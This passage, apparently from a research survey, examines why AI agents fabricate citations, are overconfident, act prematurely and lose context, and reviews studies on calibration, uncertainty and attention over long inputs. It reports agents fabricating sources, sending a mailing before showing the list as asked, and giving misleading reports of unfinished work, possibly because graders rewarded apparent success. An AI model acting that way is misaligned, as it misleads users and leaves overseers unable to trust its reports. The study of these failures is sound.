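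Fabrication was much more common after post-training, with the estimated rate on obscure questions rising from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final ones. But the rate rose in the other groups too, and the study did not find the predicted extra rise on obscure questions. The odds ratio for that extra rise was 1.09 per stage (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), where 1 means no extra rise. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, but the odds ratio was then 0.93, which is in the opposite direction from the prediction.

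This null result weakens Kalai and colleagues' argument less than it weakens Naboulsi's own hypothesis. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess whenever it lacks the answer, whether the question is obscure or unanswerable. A broad rise is roughly what one would expect from their argument, although they made no prediction about such groups.

Most of the rise in fabrication came before developers applied any preference or reward signal, which makes it harder to explain by rewards. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times higher after training on example answers and 17 times higher after preference training, with no further increase in the final stage. Example answers that always supply what the user wanted could teach the same habit by imitation. That would still be a fault of training, but an open rubric for benchmarks would not fix it unless developers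 also changed the examples.

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing the prompt and leaving the model alone. Some prompts asked for at least two citations.

| Models | Plain question | Request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 9 post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| 4 base models (extended set) | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| 11 post-trained models (extended set) | 35.2% | 74.9% |

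Asking for citations doubled fabrication in post-trained models. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources. Fabrication was 28 percentage points lower with this prompt than with the request for citations, which rules out length as the main explanation. The base models' low fabrication rates don't show that they were honest, because most of them ignored the request. Only 5% of the responses from one of them contained any citations. The fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, did provide citations, and its observed fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%, much like the rates of the post-trained models.

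Naboulsi then built a simple judge that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they had the usual format, and had no information about whether the sources existed. In one model family, it preferred the final model's response to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance. A grader that counts sources without checking them would reward the models that fabricate more. Nobody has shown that the developers of these models used such a grader.

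The study's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". Obedience would explain the same pattern, because a model that has learned to do what users ask, and cannot look anything up, will supply two references when asked for two. Research on H-Neurons, whose activity predicts hallucination, also links fabrication to excessive compliance. Obedience can help the user too. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of responses with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

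The rates are also uncertain. In a check of 150 citations, labelled only by Naboulsi, the automatic judge identified 78% of those Naboulsi had marked as fabricated. The judge also began marking citations as fabricated more readily partway through the work, though a test found no sign that this favoured one training stage over another. The difference between the prompts is large enough to remain despite these problems.

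To separate the effect of reward from that of obedience, researchers would have to change the reward during training. Naboulsi describes one such experiment from another field, in which Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. The misbehaviour spread far beyond those environments, so a reward can instil a general habit. They do not discuss citations in their report, and they had picked the environments for being easy to exploit.

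### Which failures the scoring view explains

Of the four failures, hallucination fits this view best. The view offers one reason why a model lacks some facts and another why it answers anyway instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Critics dispute how much of this is due to incentives. *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal, blames the architecture of language models. But even a model that can't avoid gaps in its knowledge could decline to answer, and whether it does should depend on how training rewarded declining.

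This view explains overconfidence less completely. A grader that only marks answers right or wrong ignores the model's stated confidence, so training does nothing to make a claim like "95% certain" accurate. That explains why stated confidence is inaccurate, but not why it is too high. Explaining that requires a grader that gives confident answers higher scores, as Xu and colleagues suppose reward models do. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits the idea that post-training does some harm.

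Under the scoring view, agents learn to act prematurely when training penalizes lookups or counts questions to the user as failures. It would be useful to know how often real agents are trained this way. If the view is right about all three failures, retraining an agent with a penalty for errors and some credit for well-placed questions should reduce them all.

Unlike the other three failures, context loss does not fit this view, because the scoring does not reward forgetting. An agent that forgets a fact it needs will give wrong answers and lose points under right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues also set aside errors that depend on information outside the prompt and the response. In their example, a user asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. A rule lost in compaction is also missing from the prompt, so the model's next step may be a good response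 to the text that remains.

They do discuss one model that uses very little context, the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which would be the same if the sentence began with "He". It can't distinguish the case where "her mind" should follow from the case where "his mind" should, so over the two sentences it is wrong at least half the time. A penalty for errors would not fix this, because the model needs more of the sentence as input.

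Scoring may still play some part when the lost information is something no grader checks. Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost the rules against cheating while benchmark scores hardly moved. Training on such scores would not reward a model for including those rules in its summaries, but rewarding it for obeying them might teach it to keep them. This could explain the publisher's missing instruction, but not why an agent loses a fact its score depends on, or fails to use such a fact when it is still in its context.

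## The view that agents cannot use their own uncertainty

A penalty for wrong answers can restrain an agent only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Another explanation of the failures is that agents are poor at this. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at separating the facts they know from the ones they are guessing. Their evidence comes from models answering short factual questions without tools. The questions have one clear answer and are often obscure, such as which US television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. In agents, they argue, a model's awareness of its knowledge boundary, the limit of what it knows, should also govern when to search and which results to trust.

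### The discrimination gap

A developer can reduce a model's errors without teaching it anything new by having it withhold the answers it is least confident about, but this works well only if its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't separate the two well enough, and they call this shortfall the discrimination gap.

The paper uses a simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to show how many right answers a model loses by withholding those it is less confident in. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap heavily, so the confidence scores have an AUROC of only 0.71 (0.5 is chance) even though they are almost perfectly calibrated. To cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it goes from 75 right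 and 25 wrong to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered. About one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong.

Yona and colleagues call the lost right answers a "utility tax". It falls to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One study they cite found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, using a measure of how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning.

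An average can hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. One model had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but it scored 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, in natural science. Withholding that model's low-confidence answers would work well in applied subjects but would not help in natural science.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap. On the factual test that Yona and colleagues plot, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the cautious ones withheld many right answers. No model combined many right answers with few errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another factual test, had similar results. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. When they didn't give the right answer, GPT-5 gave a wrong one 81% of the time and Grok 4 did so 64% of the time.

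Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the harder edition from autumn 2026, subtracts wrong answers from right ones to give a net score. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right with a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and answers wrongly in only 11% of the cases where it doesn't give the right answer, which works out at roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. If Carbon could also get 68% right by answering everything, then by abstaining it loses about one in seven of the right answers it could have given, far fewer than the simulated 52%. Nobody has published Carbon's accuracy when it answers everything, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the 52% doesn't hold for every model.

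Willingness to decline also varies a good deal between models. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of six Arabic and English models, measures what models know separately from what they do when they don't know. All six Jais models, whatever their size, mostly declined when they couldn't answer correctly, while two of the three frontier models compared mostly guessed. Yona and colleagues cite findings that step-by-step reasoning makes models decline less, but this effect also varies by model. In *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning than without, especially on niche facts, while DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

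### Faithful uncertainty

A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can still answer and say how sure it is. Yona and colleagues define hallucination as confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge doesn't count as one. This lowers the hallucination rate partly by definition, but hedging also helps the user. If a model has 100 answers at 60% confidence, declining them all would withhold 60 right ones. If it hedges instead, the user gets those 60 and knows to check.

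The hedge has to match the model's own confidence in that particular answer, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. They measure confidence by asking the same question k times:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of the k answers that contradict A) / k

They then estimate decisiveness, dec(A), the probability a reader would give to claim A from its wording alone. A response's faithfulness is 1 minus the average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over its claims.

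Suppose someone asks the magazine publisher's agent ten times which column holds the lapse date. It answers `lapsed_on` six times and gives other names four times, so its confidence in `lapsed_on` is 0.6. If it writes "The column is `lapsed_on`", a reader might put the probability at 0.95, which would make faithfulness 0.65. If it writes "It's probably `lapsed_on`, but I haven't checked", the reader might put it at 0.6, which would make faithfulness 1.

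A model that always sounds sure would score well on questions where its answers are consistent. Yona and colleagues therefore give each level of confidence equal weight when they average faithfulness. On that scale, 0.5 means a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, and current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Yona and colleagues consider faithful uncertainty achievable in principle because the wording only has to match something inside the model, which is easier than matching the world. But this also limits how much faithful uncertainty can help an agent. If the publisher's agent answers `lapsed_on` ten times out of ten, the faithful response is to state flatly that the column exists, even though it doesn't. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can remove. An agent could get that knowledge from the table description, but a fully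 confident agent has no reason to check it.

Teaching a model to hedge is also difficult. Base models rarely express doubt, so developers need example answers that express it, and the right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows at that point in training. An example answer of "I don't know" teaches false doubt if the model does know. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a rare name appears, instead of using its own confidence. Still, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that both prompting and reinforcement learning have brought models' wording closer to their confidence.

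Yona and colleagues consider the objection that their proposal would divert effort from making models more knowledgeable, and reply that the two goals complement each other. They also consider the objection that users may prefer decisive answers. They reply that a model can flag one date or one line of code as uncertain without hedging the whole answer, but they don't test how users react.

The most important objection here is that models may already represent which statements are true, and that researchers need better probes (small programs trained to read such information from a model's internal activity). Yona and colleagues doubt that one representation of truth covers every obscure fact, because probes trained on one kind of question often do poorly on another. This evidence supports their doubt but doesn't prove them right, since a better probe might succeed. Experiments on knowledge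 that models hold but do not use are directly relevant.

### Uncertainty as the control layer

Yona and colleagues argue that an agent still needs to know the limits of its knowledge when it has a search tool. It no longer has to store every fact, but it has to decide when to search, when to stop and what to believe when a result contradicts its memory. They describe uncertainty as the control layer between the model and the harness. With a usable confidence figure, the harness could follow a simple rule such as "search if confidence is below 80%". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that such a rule needs calibrated confidence, which is hard to get when an agent uses tools. A needless search and an invented answer also do different amounts of harm, so each needs its own threshold.

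Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, studied how commercial models with their vendors' search tools make this decision. They wrote 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 about facts in news articles from November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training data ended. Every question had a "not enough information" option. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones, which is close to what a working control layer would do.

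Part of that success came from the wording of the questions. Some 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the general questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score search decisions on news questions from −1 to 1, awarding points for searching and then answering correctly, and deducting points for most failures to search. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 without one. They still searched well when there was no clue, but less well than the headline figure suggests.

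Mistral Small, by contrast, searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152 it chose "not enough information". In those cases it apparently detected that it lacked the answer but still didn't use the search tool, which would have supplied it. The test ran each question only once, and a second model call converted each first answer into one of the options, so some of the 90 choices may not reflect the first answer exactly.

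### Agents that forecast their own success

For agents doing longer work, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with results on 100 programming tasks. Each task required an agent to change a real software project so that hidden tests passed. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the project but not run code. During the work, it saw the first agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change, known as a patch. In another version, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

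| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC: before, after, bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

All the estimates were far too high, and they barely distinguished successes from failures. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%.

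Discrimination was slightly worse for all three models after they saw the finished patch, though the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the work depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it couldn't look up. When it saw a patch that filled in a plausible name, it raised its estimate to 82%, and the patch failed. This is the same problem as the publisher's `lapsed_on`, except that here an agent had named the missing fact in advance.

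On exam-style questions, by contrast, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that a model's confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better after it has answered than before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 after. Working through a calculation may expose its weak steps in a way that reading a tidy patch does not.

Estimates made during the programming work show that an agent can become less overconfident without getting better at telling which runs will succeed. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through a run and 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell somewhat more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), so the drop did not help identify the runs that would fail.

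Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. For GPT, they fell about equally on successful patches (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). Rescaling the original estimates gave much better calibration. For Gemini, estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and for Claude by 16 and 8. These differences would mean better discrimination between successful and failed patches, but with so few tasks, both could be due to chance. In one case, the instruction helped by leading the reviewer to examine the code further. The original reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer told to look for bugs found code that would still leave out the required field and gave the fix 25%.

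The study's design limits what it shows about self-knowledge. The second agent ran on the same model but had no access to any uncertainty inside the run that wrote the patch, so when it judged the finished patch it was like an outside reviewer. The tasks were also all programming, and Gemini succeeded on only 22 of them.

Later agents have the same problem. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, according to The Indian Express' *Claude Opus 4.8 prioritises honesty over overconfidence, says Anthropic*. Yet *AgentTime* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points, with little correlation between their predicted and actual scores. An agent can evidently mention more flaws and still misjudge how much they matter.

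### Guesses without a warning

Most users never ask for a confidence percentage, so they can judge a model's certainty only by its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether the wording shows when a model is guessing. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version that left out the person or thing the question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The right response to most of the incomplete questions is to ask who or what is meant.

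The models asked for clarification, or declined, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Three quarters of all wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption about who or what was meant, or noted that something was missing.

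The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%). But the AUROC was only 0.56, so a user who trusted unhedged answers would often be misled.

In this study, "no hedge" includes plain statements and weak qualifiers such as "likely", and only 2.1% of the wrong answers were emphatic. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged caveats. Two raters agreed closely, but both counted many requests for clarification as errors. Sadi and colleagues relabelled 247 responses after an audit, and their reported figures include these corrections. They recorded only what the models wrote, so the models may have had a usable signal of doubt that they did not express.

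### What an agent is entitled to believe

A confidence figure applies only to a question the agent has considered. The position paper *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) argues from this point, using a philosophy of ignorance that includes questions nobody has thought to ask. An agent may be justifiably certain within its picture of a task even though that picture leaves out something important.

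Kaur and colleagues judge an agent's initiative by two quantities. Epistemic legitimacy is whether the agent understands enough to justify stepping in. Commitment is how consequential and hard to undo an action is, not when the agent stops revising. An agent that understands little may still explore and ask questions, but they call drastic action in that state "epistemic overreach". They conclude that the less an agent understands, the easier its actions should be to reverse, and that uncertainty should change what the agent does, not just add a caveat.

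By this standard, the publisher's agent could have built its doubtful list and shown it to the publisher, because a person can correct a draft, but sending the mail was overreach. The argument also covers a case that faithful uncertainty misses. Once compaction had dropped the request to see the list, the agent might have chosen to send the mail ten times out of ten. Its measured confidence in that choice would then be 1, which would not reveal that the request was missing.

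Kaur and colleagues report no experiment, and they leave open how an agent could represent epistemic legitimacy or detect a gap in its own understanding of the task. They also blame the mismatch on training that rewards speed, completion and coherent progress but rarely restraint. Their account is therefore compatible with the view that incentives cause the failures.

### A missing signal or an unused one

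Saying that an agent cannot use its uncertainty may just be another way of saying that it is overconfident. To show that uncertainty is a cause, researchers must measure it separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and show that changing it changes that behaviour.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports an experiment that strengthened or weakened confidence signals inside models that could either answer a question or abstain. The models abstained less often when the signals were strengthened and more often when they were weakened. Uncertainty was therefore a cause of abstaining, which counts against a blanket claim that models cannot use it. The confidence that models stated in words also predicted abstention, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. So a model can act on its confidence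 and still act badly, because that confidence is a poor indicator of whether its answer is right.

Three different faults could therefore lie behind the same hasty email.

| Fault | What a tester would find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | No measure of the agent's confidence separates right from wrong | More knowledge, a lookup or an outside check |
| Unused signal | Internal or repeated-sampling confidence separates them, but words and actions do not | Training or a harness that ties actions to the signal |
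| Lax threshold | Actions follow confidence, but the agent acts even when confidence is low | A higher penalty for errors |

Yona and colleagues report a discrimination gap, which is a missing uncertainty signal, and low faithfulness scores, which point to an unused one. Mistral Small's failure to search on some questions also looks like an unused signal. The programming forecasts and the missing hedges could reflect either fault, because neither study measured uncertainty inside the model doing the task. The scoring view predicts a lax threshold.

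General ability does not seem to explain the whole problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. Calibration usually improved with model size and more reasoning, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

Training may still be a cause of all three faults. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training degrades calibration, as it seems to have done in GPT-4. Rewards could also lead an agent to report confidently even when its uncertainty signal is intact. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often leave work undone and give misleading reports about it, and suggests that post-training may reward the appearance of completion. It does not test that explanation, but it notes that when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions,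 OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

To test which view is right, a researcher could leave an agent's training unchanged and give it a confidence score at each step that better separates its correct steps from its mistaken ones, as some developers have begun to do. If the agent then looked things up when the score was low, the lack of a good signal would have been at least part of the cause. If it read the low score and sent the email anyway, the problem would be how it uses the signal or what its training taught it to risk.

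## The view that learned patterns override the evidence in context

A better confidence score would do little for an agent that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the publisher's agent has opened the table description and still has it in context, but writes `lapsed_on` ten times out of ten. It has the fact it needs, and its repeated answers show no doubt to act on. Another explanation of the failures covers this case. Language models continue text according to patterns they learned in training, and those patterns compete with the evidence in the context. If the evidence has too little influence, the model writes what usually comes next.

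### How attention spreads over a long input

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to control how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model scores every token in the context for its relevance to what it is writing, then converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

It then takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. Models repeat this many times for each token they write, in different layers and with different scores.

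The weights always add up to 1, so extra text takes weight away from the text that matters. Suppose the token with the real column name scores 5 and every unrelated token scores 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the column name gets about 60% of the weight among 100 unrelated tokens, 1.5% among 10,000 and 0.15% among 100,000. At 0.15%, the column name is still in the context but has almost no effect on the average.

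Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that if the relevant token's score stays fixed, its weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows. To keep the weight constant, the score has to rise with the natural logarithm of the number of tokens. That is only 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in length, so a model could learn to do it. A passage that resembles the right one reduces the relevant token's weight more than unrelated text does. If a column name from another table scores 5, it takes as much weight as 148 unrelated tokens.

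Models also get little practice using distant text. Mohsin and colleagues cite figures for a large collection of web text that a model reads in windows of 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 20% of the token pairs in training are more than half a window apart, so the model learns less about how to use text from far back.

Attention determines what the model takes from the context. The parameters add associations learned in training, such as the convention that a column for lapse dates has a name like `lapsed_on`. Evidence in the context therefore competes with both the other text there and these learned associations.

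### When a familiar association beats the deciding fact

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) focuses on how patterns learned in training compete with the evidence in context. It gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

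The study describes this with a "latent key-task model". A key is a cue in the prompt, such as "50 metres" or "car wash". A task is what the LLM takes that cue to call for, such as choosing transport for a short trip. The LLM implicitly weighs pairs of keys and tasks, and each pair favours an answer. Let k_s and t_s be the pair behind the shortcut answer y_s, and k* and t* the pair behind the right answer y*. For a prompt z,

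P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)]

Here π is how often a key and a task occur together in the training text. The last fraction compares how strongly each pair favours its own answer, and Hu and colleagues assume it is at least 1. If training text links short distances with walking 20 times as often as it links car washes with bringing the car, "walk" is at least about 20 times as likely as "drive".

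This result depends on the strong assumption that, once the prompt has brought up the two pairs, nothing else in it shifts the balance between them. The theorem therefore describes what happens if the evidence has no influence on the choice, without showing that this is the case. In a looser version, the evidence can change the odds by a limited factor. If it favoured driving by a factor of 5, walking would still be 4 times as likely as driving.

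The main test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, then adds one fact that excludes one of them. For instance, a question might describe a physicist in terms that fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, then add that he did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because his name often occurs with special relativity. The models had no search tools. In one setting they saw only the two names, and in the other they also saw both scientists' profiles. Hu and colleagues also asked the models about each deciding fact separately, with one question per scientist.

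| Model and reasoning setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles in the prompt | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 0% | 78% |
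| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0% | 53% |

With names only, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Gemini helped write the questions, which may partly explain its low error rates. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain all the errors. Knowledge still helped, as Claude with little reasoning was wrong on 19% of the questions where it knew both facts and on 40% of the rest.

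The results with profiles count against a strong form of the view. Six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst got 3.38% wrong. The model often followed familiar associations when it had to recall the competing fact, but almost never when the prompt supplied it. An agent's history is much longer than two profiles, though, so the same fact might have less effect in it.

In every configuration, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple frequency account would predict. For Claude with little reasoning, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a specific link, such as one between a person and an award. They may be right, but they did not measure how often such links occur in the training text, so whether the frequency of these links explains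 the errors remains untested.

Their other test comes closer to showing learned patterns override evidence in context, because the prompt states the deciding fact. It consists of 500 everyday choices between two options. In one, a mechanic is waiting at the bay to read a mower's serial plate and try a new key in its fuel cap. The user asks whether to drive the mower there or walk over without it, and a model recommended walking, even though the mechanic needs the mower. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning on 36.4%. These rates show that a model can choose wrongly even when a short prompt contains all the information it needs, but not how often users would meet the problem, because the questions contain tempting wrong answers by design.

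### Why this would give fabrication and context loss one mechanism

If the publisher's agent writes `lapsed_on` when the table description is in its context, a tester can record both a hallucination and context loss. On this view, both labels describe one event, in which a learned pattern influenced the output more than the evidence did. If the description had never been in the context, there would have been no evidence there against the pattern, and the tester would have recorded only a hallucination.

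The same explanation applies when an agent ignores an instruction. In most text about mailings, somebody writes the message, builds the list and sends it. The user's request to see the list first departs from that sequence. If the request is far back in the history and has little influence on the output, the agent sends the message without showing the list.

Overconfidence also fits this view, because a strong association can produce the same wrong answer on every attempt, which looks like certainty. Premature action fits less well, because the model would need to have learned to act in situations that call for a lookup. It may have learned this from rewards for finished jobs, in which case the view would describe how those incentives take effect.

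One benchmark suggests that agents rely on learned associations even when the context contains everything they need. In *AgentLongBench* by Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), an agent must identify a hidden item from clues in a long record of guesses and tool results. One version uses Pokémon characters, and another replaces every name and attribute with a code such as "Item_84". On the task that requires combining all the clues, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% with the familiar names and shorter records, but nearly every model scored close to zero with codes. Fang and colleagues suggest that the models had partly relied on their knowledge of the characters instead of tracking the clues. Codes may also be harder to tell apart than names, which would lower the scores even if agents did not rely on learned associations.

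Training a model to rely more on its context can make it less robust when that context is missing or misleading. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found this effect in experiments with longer training contexts, which could also improve results when the test supplied useful context. Its theory treats the context and the parameters as alternative places to keep the information a task needs, so a model that has the information in its context during training can store less of it in its parameters. An agent trained this way might read the table description more faithfully, but do worse after compaction had removed it.

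### Whether length alone does harm

If crowding out causes failures, performance should fall as irrelevant text grows, even if the question and the evidence stay the same. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a company that makes retrieval software, found this in 18 models. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked about it. In one test, the sentence gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, and the text also contained similar sentences that didn't answer the question, such as one giving the best tip from a college professor. Adding one such sentence lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further.

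When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. Because the models faced the same difficulty, something besides crowding, presumably training, determined which kind of error each made.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models fail because they can't find the evidence. They put a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays in between. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the problem exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but its accuracy on MMLU fell by 24.2%.

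Performance still fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, and when they put the problem right next to the question. It also fell when they masked the filler, which kept the distance the same but stopped the model from attending to the filler. The masking test used two small models, with seven or eight billion parameters. Blank space reduced the performance of larger commercial models much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems, 1 on MMLU and none on simple sums.

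The model regained much of the lost accuracy when it first recited the evidence and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. On the mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this method raised the small Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method helps only if the model copies the right passage, but the improvement suggests that the rest of the text had lowered accuracy.

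Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that length is not to blame. Each context contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to complete a sentence with the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When statements of the same form filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Masking the neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, though the same filler did not lower it when the model could see it. Masking is a poor way to measure the effect of length because it creates gaps between positions that the model never sees in training.

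The attention measurements fit the crowding account. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the attention weight on the correct statement accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length accounted for only 2% to 8%. Liu did not alter the attention, so these results show only a correlation.

This study exaggerates the effect of competition, however, because most of the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the context shows which code is right, so any reader would have to guess. Statements about other things, which a careful reader could rule out, did little harm in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, where accuracy stayed at 97% or more if no statement contradicted the right one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents need to remove outdated or conflicting statements from their histories, but weaker evidence that models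 confuse things they could have told apart.

Liu also confirms part of the argument that longer context lowers accuracy. On MMLU questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. None of Liu's models in the retrieval test had more than three billion parameters, so neutral text may affect larger models differently.

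### Long inputs in agents' work

An agent's history usually affects what it does next. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents 15 office and data tasks and kept the instructions the same while varying the amount of data in each environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each agent attempted 75 versions of the tasks at each length.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
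| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The failures in the long runs resemble the ones in the publisher's story. One agent ignored an instruction to keep the column names of an existing file. Another read the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped as if it had seen them all. A third correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Zeng and colleagues found such failures only rarely in short contexts, so context loss, premature action and hallucination all seem to become more common as the context grows. They give examples of these failures but don't report how often each occurred.

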